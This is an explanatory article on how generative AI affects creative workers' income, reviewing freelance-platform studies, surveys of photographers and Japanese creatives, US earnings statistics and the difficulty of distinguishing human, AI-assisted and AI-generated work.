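# Generative AI, the income of creative workers, and the difficulty of telling human, assisted and AI-generated work apart

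## How do creative workers earn, and where does AI enter the work?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, after training on large collections of existing work. It came into wide public use after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It now produces articles, illustrations, songs and narration that compete with the work of people who make these for a living, and many of those people use it themselves. Its effect on their income depends partly on how they earn. It also depends on whether buyers can tell human work from AI-generated work, because creative workers can charge extra for human work only if buyers recognise and value it.

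### Salaries, fees, royalties, licences and pools

Staff reporters and in-house designers are paid a salary for their time, and their employer normally owns the work they produce. Freelancers earn mostly from commissions. A client orders a specific piece, such as an article or a book cover, and pays an agreed fee or a rate per word or hour.

A royalty is a share of the money from each copy sold. Book publishers usually pay some of it early, as an advance. Wood (2026), in *When can writers quit their day job?*, describes the advance as a loan repaid from royalties, so the author receives nothing more from sales until the royalties have covered it. A licence is permission to use a work while the maker keeps the copyright, as when a photographer lets an advertiser use a photograph. Some subscription platforms instead set aside a pool of money and divide it among makers according to how much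 subscribers read or play their work. Amazon said that authors in its Kindle Unlimited service earned more than $260 million from such a pool in 2018 (Publishers Weekly, *Breaking Down Financial Woes for Writers*, 2019).

Few creative workers live on only one of these kinds of income. The Authors Guild (2023), a professional body for writers in the United States, surveyed 5,699 published authors about their 2022 income. The median full-time author made $10,000 from books, and $20,000 when editing, teaching, journalism and similar work were included. Such an author earns royalties, fees and perhaps a wage, and AI can affect each differently.

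Freelancing is common because clients tend to need one piece at a time. A magazine may want a dozen illustrations a month, each in a different style, and has no reason to employ a dozen illustrators. In the European Union in 2024, 45.1% of artists and writers were self-employed, against 13.6% of all workers, according to Eurostat's *Culture statistics* (2025). Among those with an employer, 71.9% had a permanent contract, compared with 87.1% of all employees. One in ten artists and writers held a second job. That figure is probably too low, because Eurostat classifies people by their main job, so a novelist who teaches full time counts as a teacher. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *New free report sheds light on the status of artists* puts the share of artists with more than one job at 68%.

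Artists' income is also low and unstable. Most artists work on short projects or commissions without a workplace pension or paid leave, according to Artquest's *Who Gets to be an Artist*. *New Report* (2024), from CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, covers 1,451 visual artists in the UK. Those whose main occupation was art had a median self-employed income of £12,500, and 80% of the artists called their earnings unstable or very unstable, according to Smith's *Women artists now earn 40 per cent less than men* (2024).

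Much of the decline in creative workers' incomes came before generative AI. CREATe found that the median self-employed income of UK visual artists fell by 47.5% in real terms between 2010 and 2023, and its lead researchers point to the pandemic and Brexit. US freelance journalism pay rates have barely moved since 2000, according to National Writers Union data reported in *Freelance journalism rates have barely changed since 2000* (Novak and byers, 2026). Estimates of AI's effect on incomes need to account for the decline that was already under way.

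### Four channels from AI to income

AI reduces creative workers' income most directly when a client or employer uses it for work they would have hired a person to do. This reduces income from salaries and commission fees, which depend on someone deciding to hire. The replacement can happen one task at a time. In Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* (2026), creative workers reported doing fewer social media pieces because some clients now generate those themselves. Adobe sells AI tools, so it has little reason to exaggerate that kind of loss.

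A novelist can lose income to competition without being dismissed, because thousands of new AI-written novels appear in the same shop and some readers buy those instead. The payments at risk are royalties, licence fees and shares of subscription pools, which are divided among all the makers. Market dilution, a term from US copyright disputes over AI training, means a loss of sales or attention caused by the number of new works, even if none of them copies an existing one. The number of new titles appearing on Amazon each month nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025 (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*).

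AI can also let a worker produce more. In *A.I. and the Writing Profession* (Bernoff, 2025), a survey of writers, non-fiction writing professionals who used AI had an average productivity gain of 31% by their own estimate. Who benefits from such a gain depends on how the worker is paid. If an illustrator charges £300 for a picture and cuts the work from six hours to four, her hourly earnings rise from £50 to £75 as long as the fee holds, but she needs more commissions to raise her total income. An illustrator who bills £50 an hour now earns £200 for the same picture instead of £300. A salaried designer earns the same as before, though her employer may start to expect more pictures or decide that the department needs fewer designers. Authors on royalties can produce more books, but they earn more only if readers buy them.

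The last channel changes the work from making to correcting. A client generates an image or a draft and hires a person to fix it. One 3D artist surveyed for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) described receiving AI images from clients as a starting point. Adobe sees creative labour moving towards selection, direction and dealing with clients. Commission fees are the most exposed, because a client may price the job as a repair even when it takes as long as making a new piece. Someone who only fixes a draft may also have a weaker claim to a royalty. A salaried worker's job can change considerably before their pay does.

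### A scale with blurred edges

It is more useful to place creative works on a scale with three regions than to call each one either human or AI, as people often do. A human-authored work has no AI-generated material in its finished form. An AI-assisted work is made by a person who used AI for part of the job, such as correcting spelling or rewriting whole passages. An AI-generated (or synthetic) work is made by AI, with little human contribution beyond instructions and selection.

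Brewster (2026), in *Stop asking writers if they used AI. Just ask them how much*, proposes a six-step label for writers to print beside their names. It fits over the three regions fairly well:

| Brewster's label | What AI did | Region |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Nothing beyond spellcheck | Human-authored |
| Assisted | Research, headline ideas or grammar fixes, but no rewriting | Human-authored text, AI-assisted process |
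| Polished | Rewrote parts of a full human draft | AI-assisted |
| Co-written | Traded passages with the author, who then edited | AI-assisted |
| Ghostwritten | Wrote the first draft from the author's notes | AI-assisted, near the far edge |
| A.I. Slop | Wrote the piece from a prompt alone | AI-generated |

The second row shows why the boundaries between categories are unclear. A writer who uses a chatbot only for research puts no AI-generated words on the page, but AI still did part of the work. Laws and platforms also set these boundaries in different places.

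A single scale also combines things that can differ, such as who had the idea and who wrote the sentences. In August 2026 the investor Stanley Druckenmiller said he had used AI on an opinion piece for the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Brewster, Druckenmiller had rejected many of the chatbot's suggestions and said it did not write the whole piece. Pangram, an AI detector (software that estimates from style and statistical patterns whether a work is AI-generated), scored the article 100% AI. The score and Druckenmiller's account may not conflict, because a chatbot that polishes every paragraph can leave its style on an argument that a person supplied.

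### One article, from idea to page

Imagine a magazine feature about otters returning to a city river, with one painted illustration.

AI can enter a writer's work at any stage. She may get an idea on a walk, or ask a chatbot for ten story ideas and choose the fourth. If the story is about wildlife, she can read the surveys herself, or have AI summarise them and then check the parts she plans to use. She might outline the story from her notebook, or give her notes to a chatbot and have it write the outline. She can type the draft herself or have AI produce it from her interview transcripts. In the rewrite, AI may tighten her sentences, or she may rework an AI draft line by line until little of its wording is left.

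Meanwhile the illustrator starts a sketch, which she may draw in pencil or base on an AI mock-up that the art editor sent as a guide. She colours it by hand, or lets software suggest a palette and fill in the water. She might then scan the painting as it is, or use a generative tool to extend the riverbank so that the picture fits the page. She could also have generated the whole image from a prompt.

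AI could therefore enter at eight stages: idea, research, outline, draft, rewrite, sketch, colouring and final image. If AI was either used or not used at each stage, one printed page has 2⁸, or 256, possible histories. The reader sees only words, a picture and two names. Help with the idea or the research leaves no distinctive mark, because a fact looks the same however the writer found it. Later stages also cover earlier ones, so an AI sketch can disappear under paint. AI detectors look for the statistical traces that long stretches of AI wording may carry, but nobody can use those traces to find out who thought of the otters.

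Jiang and colleagues found that some visual artists record themselves at work in case they are accused of using AI. Writers can show their drafts and notes, but Friedman (2026) argues in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* that these are weak evidence, because a writer can load real notes and drafts into a chatbot and ask it to fix the plot or finish the book. She describes an author whose agent dropped her even though she had shown 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans after a publisher's detector raised suspicions. Drafts can also count against a writer. A Canadian publisher dropped a novelist after finding evidence of AI use in early versions of his manuscript.

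### How many creative workers use AI?

The reported share of writers who use AI depends heavily on who runs the survey and which writers they ask. Bernoff surveyed 1,190 writing professionals in 2025, mostly writers of non-fiction, marketing and journalism, along with some editors. Of these, 61% used AI at least sometimes and 26% used it daily. The share was 84% among people who write "thought leadership" (articles that present executives as experts), 44% among journalists and 33% among copy editors. Of the 291 fiction authors he counted separately, 42% used AI. Reimers and Waldfogel report a similar share from another 2025 survey, of 1,229 authors by the book-promotion service BookBub, in which 45% used AI and 48% neither used it nor planned to.

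Much of this use is for tasks other than drafting. Among the AI users in Bernoff's professional group, 72% had it suggest titles, 71% used it in place of web search, 68% brainstormed with it and 58% had it make outlines. 63% of users, or about 38% of the whole group, generated text that they then edited. Only 7% of users, or about 4% of the whole group, published AI text without significant editing. These answers suggest that AI-assisted work is far more common in this group than AI-generated work.

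The figures for visual artists are harder to reconcile. Jiang and colleagues surveyed 378 professionals between October 2025 and January 2026, checking portfolios or other evidence for those recruited online, and found that 85% never used generative AI in their work. Adobe surveyed 1,433 professionals and hobbyists in the US and UK in April 2026 and found that generative AI was common in some tasks. Among US photography professionals, 57.6% made substantial use of it to remove distracting backgrounds and 45.1% to retouch colour and tone, but only 8.1% did so when setting up cameras and lights.

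Part of the gap comes from occupation, since illustrators and product photographers do different jobs. Part of it surely comes from recruitment. Jiang and colleagues found most of their artists through social media and warn that strong negative views may be over-represented, while Adobe has products to sell. Bernoff recruited respondents through newsletters and professional associations, and a ghostwriting agency was behind the project. None of these is a random sample of the trade, so averaging their results would be a mistake.

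The figures for writers are also becoming out of date. Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI and the Writing Profession Survey 2026* (2026) repeats Bernoff's survey, with results due in early 2027. The share of the US public who never use AI to write fell from 60% in August 2025 to 51% about a year later, according to YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, so use among professional writers has probably risen too.

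### Separating AI from everything else

Since many creative incomes were falling before 2022, comparing them before and after ChatGPT proves little. Economists often turn to a method called difference-in-differences. They compare the change in a group that AI affects strongly with the change in a similar group that it affects less. Here is an invented example, with average monthly earnings:

| | Before | After | Change |
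|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriters (more affected) | $2,000 | $1,500 | −$500 |
| Event photographers (less affected) | $2,400 | $2,200 | −$200 |

The photographers' loss of $200 stands in for whatever hit all freelancers, such as a weak economy. Subtracting it from the copywriters' loss gives the estimate:

(1,500 − 2,000) − (2,200 − 2,400) = −500 + 200 = −$300

So AI cost the average copywriter $300 a month, and the other $200 would have been lost anyway. This method assumes that, without AI, both groups' earnings would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. This assumption is known as parallel trends. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers usually check whether the two groups' earnings moved together in the years before AI. That makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove that it holds for the years after.

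The $300 estimate could be too high or too low. If copywriters' income was already falling faster than photographers', it is too high. If AI retouching also cut what photographers could charge, or if out-of-work copywriters took up photography and pushed down fees, then AI also reduced the comparison group's income and the estimate is too low. The result also depends on whether the comparison uses dollars or percentages. If copywriters had lost the same percentage as photographers, about 8.3%, they would have ended at $1,833, and the estimated effect would be $333.

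Reimers and Waldfogel apply the method to the quality of new books, comparing Amazon categories where the number of new titles rose sharply with categories where it grew slowly. They assume that AI had a larger effect on the fast-growing categories. The slow-growing categories very likely contain some AI-written books too, so the estimate measures the effect of more AI compared with less, and the full effect could be larger.

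## Have freelancers lost jobs and pay?

Writers on online freelance platforms lost work after ChatGPT appeared, and the newest records show the loss still growing. Designers and illustrators probably lost some too, though the evidence for this is weaker. On platforms such as Upwork, clients post short jobs and freelancers from around the world apply. The platforms log postings and contracts, so researchers can count work instead of relying on people's memories. Any effect of AI ought to appear early on these platforms, because clients can stop ordering articles from one week to the next, while employers usually take longer to cut salaried posts.

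### The first months

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They used difference-in-differences to compare writers, proofreaders and copy-editors with freelancers in less affected occupations. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, the same economists list administrative services, video editing and data entry among the less affected occupations. After ChatGPT's release, writers' monthly contracts fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%, relative to the comparison group. In the same kind of comparison for freelancers in design, image editing and art, contracts fell by 2.1% and earnings by 5.2% after OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022. Without the paper's control variables, such as past income and feedback scores,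 the fall in writers' earnings shrinks to 3.5% and is no longer statistically significant.

These percentages probably understate the losses. Freelancers in the writing sample worked in only 18% of months. To include the months without work, the economists used a transformation that behaves like a logarithm but can handle zeros. With so many zeros, the results can't be read as plain percentages. Two other estimates are easier to interpret. The chance that a writer started any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, and writers who did find work took 4.7% fewer jobs. Given the 18% base, the two declines together imply that writers' jobs fell by roughly 11%. The same rough calculation for designers gives 7% or 8%.

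Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) counted job posts instead of contracts in *Who Is AI Replacing?* and found larger effects. According to The Decoder, they used 1.4 million posts from a large global platform between July 2021 and July 2023. In the published version, they report that posts for writing and coding fell by 21% within eight months of ChatGPT's release, compared with posts for jobs that depend on manual skills. Posts for writing alone fell by about 30%. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after the image generators came out.

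*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found falling demand for text and coding work. According to *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of Kenyan freelancers, Liu and colleagues found no such fall for image work. This seems to conflict with the studies that found losses among designers, but those studies measured the change from the release of image generators. Liu and colleagues measured it from the release of ChatGPT, which at first could not make pictures.

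Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of the early period in *Winners and losers of generative AI*. They sorted more than three million job postings from an unnamed platform into 116 groups by skill, then labelled each group with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o and checked the labels by hand. Twelve groups, mostly writing and translation, counted as substitutable, meaning a non-expert with a chatbot could do the work about as well as an expert. Another 59 were complementary, meaning a chatbot could halve an expert's time without replacing the expert. The remaining 45 were largely unaffected.

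Between September 2021 and August 2023, postings for substitutable work fell by 24% relative to unaffected work. More than half of that gap came from a 17% rise in postings for unaffected work. Postings for substitutable work themselves fell by about 11% (1.17 × 0.76 ≈ 0.89). Teutloff and colleagues give 7% because they subtracted 17 from 24 instead of multiplying the two changes.

Short jobs took most of the damage. Among jobs of up to three weeks, substitutable postings fell by 25% against the unaffected group. For jobs of 18 weeks or more the estimate was 6%, which could easily be chance. The type of writing also mattered a great deal:

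| Type of work | Change in postings relative to unaffected work |
|---|---|
| "About us" pages | −59% |
| Property writing | −52% |
| Translation, Western European languages | −23% |
| Blog content | −20% |
| Fiction, editing, explainer-video scripts | No significant fall |
| AI chatbot development | +179% |

The individual rows are less reliable than the overall result, because some of these groups may already have been rising or falling before ChatGPT was released. The gains went mainly to programmers, and few freelancers who wrote "About us" pages could have moved into chatbot development in nine months.

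Most of the lost income seems to have come from fewer jobs, not lower fees. In the Upwork data, writers who found work in a given month took 4.7% fewer jobs and earned 5.1% less, so their pay per job barely changed, though the earnings figure is imprecise. Teutloff and colleagues found no significant change in the budgets clients posted, and they note that Liu and colleagues found no drop in project values either. But Teutloff and colleagues' point estimate for substitutable work is a 12% fall in budgets, just short of statistical significance, so a moderate cut in fees could have gone undetected.

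### Did the best freelancers lose most?

Hui and colleagues found signs that successful freelancers lost more than others, but the size of this effect is easy to misread. According to the publisher's press release, INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), every 1% increase in past earnings brought a further 0.5% drop in jobs and a 1.7% drop in monthly income. The same claim appears in the paper's text, but if it were true, a writer who had earned 20% more than a colleague would lose a further 34% of her monthly income.

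According to the notes to the paper's tables, past earnings are measured in log-like units, so the 0.5% and 1.7% apply to a freelancer whose past earnings were about 2.7 times as high, not 1% higher. A writer who had earned ten times as much as a colleague would lose about 1.2% more jobs and 3.9% more income. For designers, the figures are about 2.5% and 7.6%.

More successful freelancers appear to have lost more, but the effect is mild and inconsistent. The extra income loss for high-earning writers is only weakly significant, and the number of past jobs made no clear difference. Writers with Upwork's "Top Rated" badge lost more than those without it, but designers with the badge did not measurably lose more. Part of the pattern may arise simply because freelancers who rarely find work have little work or pay to lose.

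Beginners did badly in a different part of the market, complementary work such as web development. Teutloff and colleagues found that postings open to novices in this work fell by 15% relative to unaffected work. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review that shares two authors with that study, calls the platform evidence on novices mild. Clients may still want expert programmers but no longer need junior ones, whereas they may no longer see a reason to pay for the best writer when they need a product description.

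### Did the losses grow?

All of these results concern early generative AI tools. The Upwork records that Hui and colleagues used end five months after ChatGPT's release, and Teutloff's end after nine. AI has improved much since then, so these figures can't establish how it affects freelancers now.

The best later evidence comes from Siddiq and Zhang (2026), who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026 in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*. They scored each job category by the share of its tasks that a language model could speed up by at least half. Compared with unexposed categories, contracts in the most exposed one, translation, fell by an average of 7.0% after ChatGPT's release. The drop was 9.6% in the last four quarters, which implies about 6% in the first ten. A freelancer of average exposure would lose roughly a third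 as much.

These percentages also understate the change, because Siddiq and Zhang measured the logarithm of contracts plus one, again to keep the zeros in the data. For a freelancer who used to win two contracts a quarter, their 7.0% means about 10% fewer contracts, and their 9.6% means about 14% fewer.

The sample probably also understates the harm to freelancers, because it includes only those who had a contract in 2022 and still had a visible profile in March 2026. Anyone who gave up and closed their account is missing. The effect clearly grew, but much more slowly than the tools improved.

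Siddiq and Zhang also found a change in how clients choose. They built a model that predicts each freelancer's contracts from the profile and the posted hourly rate, and measured how much each part contributes. In the most exposed work, the combined weight of self-description, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8%, while the weight of price rose by 1.1%. By the last four quarters, demand in that work had also shifted measurably towards cheaper freelancers. Clients may expect a cheap translator using AI to produce work nearly as good as an expensive translator's, which would make a long record of good reviews less valuable. However, the rates and most profile details come from a single snapshot in March 2026, and clients may have seen different ones when they were hiring.

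More recent still are the posting counts in Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a report by staff at OpenAI and Upwork. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall. Over the following year, creative categories moved in different directions:

| Category | Share of Upwork postings, first half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Relative change in share |
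|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

A falling share does not prove that AI was the cause, and a category can lose share while its number of postings rises. But content writing lost almost a third of its share in a single year, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, so the decline does not look like a one-off shock that has worn off. Graphic design's share barely changed, which fits poorly with the idea that image generators are steadily taking away designers' work.

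Chin and colleagues also found that jobs calling for AI skills or tools, or for improving AI output, had fixed budgets 52% higher than other jobs in the same category and month. Posted hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher, while hourly contracts ran to 41% more hours. So these clients buy bigger projects but pay hardly more per hour. OpenAI and Upwork both gain if freelancers see AI as a source of larger jobs, and the budget figure alone would make AI look better for freelancers than the hourly rate does.

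### Are the comparisons fair?

All these estimates assume that the exposed and less exposed groups would have followed parallel trends without the AI tools. Before the tools appeared, the groups did move roughly together. Hui and colleagues found similar month-by-month trends in both groups. They also matched freelancers with similar pay, education and work histories, which generally made the estimated losses larger. To rule out seasonal swings, they compared the affected freelancers with themselves in the same months a year earlier and again found losses. Teutloff and colleagues found a steady gap between their groups in all but one week before ChatGPT's launch. When they reran the analysis with a false launch date in May 2022, the effect disappeared.

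None of these checks can rule out that something else, such as cuts to marketing budgets, reduced demand for freelance writing in the winter of 2022–23. But that would not explain why designers began to lose work after April 2022.

A harder problem is that the data cover only work arranged through the platform. If a client left Upwork and paid the same writer directly, the data would show a lost job although the writer had lost nothing. Hui and colleagues cite earlier research that few freelancers use several platforms and that online hiring is a poor substitute for offline hiring. Teutloff and colleagues report that visits to their platform's website held steady around the launch. A general move away from a platform would also reduce every kind of work and largely cancel out in the comparison, so only a shift among writing clients in particular could produce these results. Such a shift is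 harder to rule out in the later data, because Upwork's total postings fell between 2023 and 2025.

Displaced writers may also have moved into the comparison group. Chin and colleagues cite a study by Yiu and co-authors, who found that freelancers more exposed to AI moved away from their old fields and bid for higher-value contracts. If they crowded into the less affected occupations, the true loss of earnings is larger than Hui and colleagues estimate. Such moves matter less for counts of job posts, since clients decide how many to publish.

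The early data show no sign that freelancers left in large numbers. Teutloff and colleagues found that applicants per substitutable job rose by 22% relative to unaffected work, almost entirely because there were fewer jobs. The total number of applications did not change significantly, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate shift.

AI can also increase work in the comparison group. For example, a business that saves money on blog posts may spend it on a video. If such shifts explain some of the 17% growth in Teutloff's unaffected postings, the 24% gap counts them twice, once as a loss in substitutable work and once as growth in the comparison group. The fall of about 11% is closer to what freelancers in substitutable work experienced on the platform, because the 24% also includes growth they might have shared in.

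Over time, the comparison groups have come to include more work that AI can do. Teutloff and colleagues treated most graphic design as unaffected, and removing it left their results virtually unchanged. But Siddiq and Zhang measured exposure only to text models, so they counted audio and music production as unexposed up to 2026, even though AI now generates songs and narration. Their estimate of how much the losses have grown is therefore probably too low, and it provides very little evidence about illustrators or musicians.

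### How typical are platform freelancers?

For most people in these records, platform work is a sideline. Freelancers in Hui and colleagues' writing sample, which includes the comparison occupations, earned an average of $181 a month on Upwork, and only 16% lived in the United States. In Siddiq and Zhang's data, more than half of the quarterly records for individual freelancers showed no new contract. A 10% fall in platform jobs could mean a much smaller fall in a freelancer's total income, or a larger one if their other clients also turned to AI.

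Platform jobs also tend to be unusually short and self-contained, with a clear deliverable, which makes them the easiest for a client to hand to a chatbot. Hui and colleagues warn that their estimates may not carry over to ordinary employment, where one person does many connected tasks. The weak effect on jobs of 18 weeks or more and the lack of a clear fall in fiction writing support that warning. The platform results are a fair guide for a copywriter who lives on one-off product descriptions, but a poor one for an illustrator who works with the same few art editors every year, and they do not cover a novelist's royalties.

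## Why do surveys and national statistics disagree?

Many creative workers say in surveys that AI has cost them work, yet US statistics show no clear fall in artists' average earnings up to 2024. Most of the disagreement arises because surveys usually measure whether workers report losing anything to AI, while the statistics measure average pay and the number of people with jobs, whatever caused them to change.

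Surveys and national statistics both include workers who never appear in the platform records, where writers' losses are clearest. When Freelance Association Japan (2026) asked 1,426 freelancers of all kinds how they find work, 68% named personal contacts and only 21% named crowdsourcing sites.

### Photographers in the UK

In January 2026 the Association of Photographers (AOP), a UK professional body, published a survey in which 58% of respondents said they had lost commissioned work to generative AI. About 600 of its 3,000 members replied, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI*. The share for the whole membership could therefore be anywhere from 12%, if none of the other members had lost work, to 92%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the true share is probably below 58%, because photographers who have lost work have more reason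 to answer.

The Association of Photographers also used the survey in a campaign. Its press release, *Brave New World?* (2026), presents the results alongside a report by five creators' organisations and accuses AI companies of "industrial-scale theft". Members may well have known which answers would help the campaign. The association's 3,000 members also include students, agents and affiliated businesses, so the exact share of working photographers who replied is unknown.

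In September 2024, 30% of respondents had reported lost commissions, according to 1854 Photography's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves*. The share reached 58% in early 2025 and was the same a year later. During that year, the average reported loss rose from about £14,400 to £34,900 per person, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*. The average loss can rise while the share stays the same because a photographer who lost one job last year and five this year answers yes both times.

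The average loss is much less reliable than the 58%. It is nearly three times the £12,500 median self-employed income that CREATe found for UK visual artists. AOP members may be better paid, since many shoot for advertisers, and a few large losses can pull up an average. One member reported losing between £50,000 and £100,000 of turnover, which is money billed before costs such as studio hire.

The loss figures may come from very few photographers. PetaPixel gives the total loss as "£1,012 million ($1.4M)". The dollar amount suggests the total was £1.012 million, which, divided by the average loss of £34,900, gives 29 people. If so, only about one respondent in twenty gave a figure for their loss. A year earlier, AOP calculated a total of £43.2 million by multiplying its average loss of £14,400 by its whole membership, which treated students and agents as photographers who had lost that amount.

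Other figures from the survey don't fit together either. AOP says the number of commissioned images that members licensed fell by 65%, but Videomaker reports that the average fell from 10,500 images per person to 4,800, a drop of 54%. The press release also says that income fell by 142%, but fees can't fall by more than 100%, and the 142% is actually the rise in the average reported loss. According to PetaPixel, respondents' income rose by 10% over the year.

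So the survey is decent evidence that about 350 photographers believe AI has taken work from them. It can't establish whether photographers have become poorer, or by how much. The 58% figure also doesn't apply to other trades. In the joint report, almost a third of illustrators reported lost work, according to IFOW, a British research institute.

### Two surveys in Japan

Two Japanese surveys asked a more useful question, whether AI had reduced the respondent's income, and got quite different answers. The Freelance League of Japan surveyed 24,991 creative workers in October 2025, and about 12% reported losing income to AI over the past year, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. The newspaper Nikkei and the Freelance Association surveyed about 300 visual creators in March and April 2026, and 22% reported losing income, 9% reported gaining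 and 49% reported no change, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A random sample of 300 that gives a result of 22% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 17% to 27%, but probably not 12%. However, neither sample was random, and the surveys differ in several other ways.

| | Freelance League | Nikkei and Freelance Association |
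|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2025 | March–April 2026 |
| Replies | 24,991 | About 300 |
| Respondents | Mostly illustrators and manga artists, with some writers and video producers | Visual creators, such as illustrators and designers |
| Lost about half or more | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| Lost less than that | 9.3% (losses of 10% or more) | 17.6% (apparently any loss) |
| All who lost income | 12% | 22% |

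The surveys' results probably differ mainly because of wording. The League's 12% consists of 9.3% who lost between 10% and 50% of their income and 2.7% who lost more than half. An illustrator whose income fell by 5% therefore seems not to be counted, whereas in the Nikkei survey she could say that her income had decreased. The two surveys' results are similar for severe losses. A fifth of the Nikkei respondents who lost income said their sales had fallen by half or more, which is 4.4% of the whole sample, or about 13 people. With so few people, the difference from the League's 2.7% could easily be chance. Most of the gap comes from smaller losses, which is what we would expect if the League's figure left out falls below 10%.

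Occupation explains at most half the gap. Amber V reports in *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI "a serious threat"* that 71.3% of the League's respondents draw for a living. Even if all of the 12% who lost income were in this group, the rate among those who draw would be 12 ÷ 0.713, or about 17%.

The Nikkei sample also included designers, who may have lost less than illustrators. Unseen Japan's *20% of Japan's Manga Artists and Illustrators* describes a separate survey by the Japan Illustration Association. In that survey, 76% of manga artists and 59% of illustrators disliked AI, while web and graphic designers tended to find it useful. Opinions of AI are a poor measure of income, but they give some reason to think that including designers lowered the Nikkei figure.

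The surveys' dates could explain some of the remaining difference. Each survey covered the year before it was conducted. The two periods overlap by about half, but only the Nikkei survey includes the winter of 2025–26, when AI may have displaced more work.

How respondents were recruited could also matter. The Freelance Association recruited for its general survey through its newsletter and social media accounts, and 73% of respondents earned all their personal income from freelancing. If its joint survey with Nikkei reached similar people, they had more income at risk than someone who draws a few commissions at weekends and fills in an online form. Losing two commissions a year may barely change the total income of a part-timer with an office salary.

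Both surveys also rely on respondents to name the cause, but a client who stops ordering seldom explains why. An illustrator may blame AI when the client had cut its budget, or may never learn that the client now generates the pictures with AI.

Asking only for income avoids that problem but makes comparisons between surveys depend on who responds. The Japanese animators' association, JAniCA, surveyed 983 animation workers for its *アニメーション制作者実態調査2026* (2026). Their average income was ¥4.446 million, 2.4% less than in the association's late 2022 survey, and the median fell from ¥4.225 million to ¥4 million. But the new respondents were on average a year younger and had 1.4 fewer years of experience, which could explain the whole decline.

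### Artists' earnings in the United States

In *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, Makridis (2025; published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026) looked for an effect in data that did not depend on artists' opinions of AI. Makridis scored artistic occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning the share of their tasks that a language model could plausibly do or help with. Dancers score about 0.04, actors 0.18, special effects artists and animators 0.54, and music directors and composers 0.70, according to Makridis's *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*. The study then used difference-in-differences to compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones from 2017 to 2024.

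The data came from two national sources. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics collect wages and staff numbers from employers and leave out the self-employed. The American Community Survey collects answers from households, so it also covers freelancers.

In the employers' data, the estimated effect of greater exposure on earnings was slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the household data, artists in exposed occupations earned modestly more in 2023, and some of that gain faded in 2024. The results for jobs are less reassuring, since employment in exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023 in some versions of the analysis. In an article for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis points out that hiring and contracting can change before wages do, so early harm would likely appear in employment.

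Hours rose more clearly than earnings. If an animator still earns $50,000 a year but works 5% more hours, her hourly pay has fallen by almost 5%, and a study of yearly earnings wouldn't show the drop. Makridis suggests that artists may be trying more versions and doing more coordination for no extra pay. However, hours began rising in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so ChatGPT can't have started the trend.

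These results rule out a collapse in relative earnings but not a moderate fall. Makridis told the W. P. Carey School of Business (*Post-ChatGPT*, 2026) that the standard errors were high, which makes the estimates imprecise, and that the research covers only the early days of generative AI. The exposure scores also leave out image generators, as Siddiq and Zhang's do.

Comparing more exposed artists with less exposed ones also misses any loss that AI causes to both groups equally, while the pandemic could make AI's effect on jobs look worse than it was. Dancers and actors, who are the least exposed to AI, lost much of their live work in 2020 and regained it over the following years. Their recovery could make employment growth in the more exposed occupations look weak by comparison in 2023, even if AI had no effect.

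### Jobs in the creative industries

Job numbers look much worse than average earnings. *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026) reports that American creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. The only comparable stretches of job losses in US media came during the 2001 and 2008 recessions, and the country is not in a recession now.

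Nearly half of the losses were in film and sound recording. The film and television industry lost more than 100,000 jobs, almost a third of its total. Written publishing lost more than 70,000. The remaining 30,000 or so were in other fields, including broadcasting, streaming and graphic design.

Politano's best evidence that AI contributes to the job losses is a comparison with in-person entertainment. Every branch of the digital arts is losing jobs, while in-person entertainment is still growing at a healthy pace. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing workers, because AI can generate a video but can't put on a concert.

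But the other causes that Politano names would produce the same pattern. Hollywood studios have been merging, companies have moved production abroad, and audiences have been leaving traditional media for social media creators. All three can cut jobs in film studios without affecting concert halls. The comparison is good evidence against a general slump in entertainment spending, but it cannot separate the effects of AI from those of other problems in digital media.

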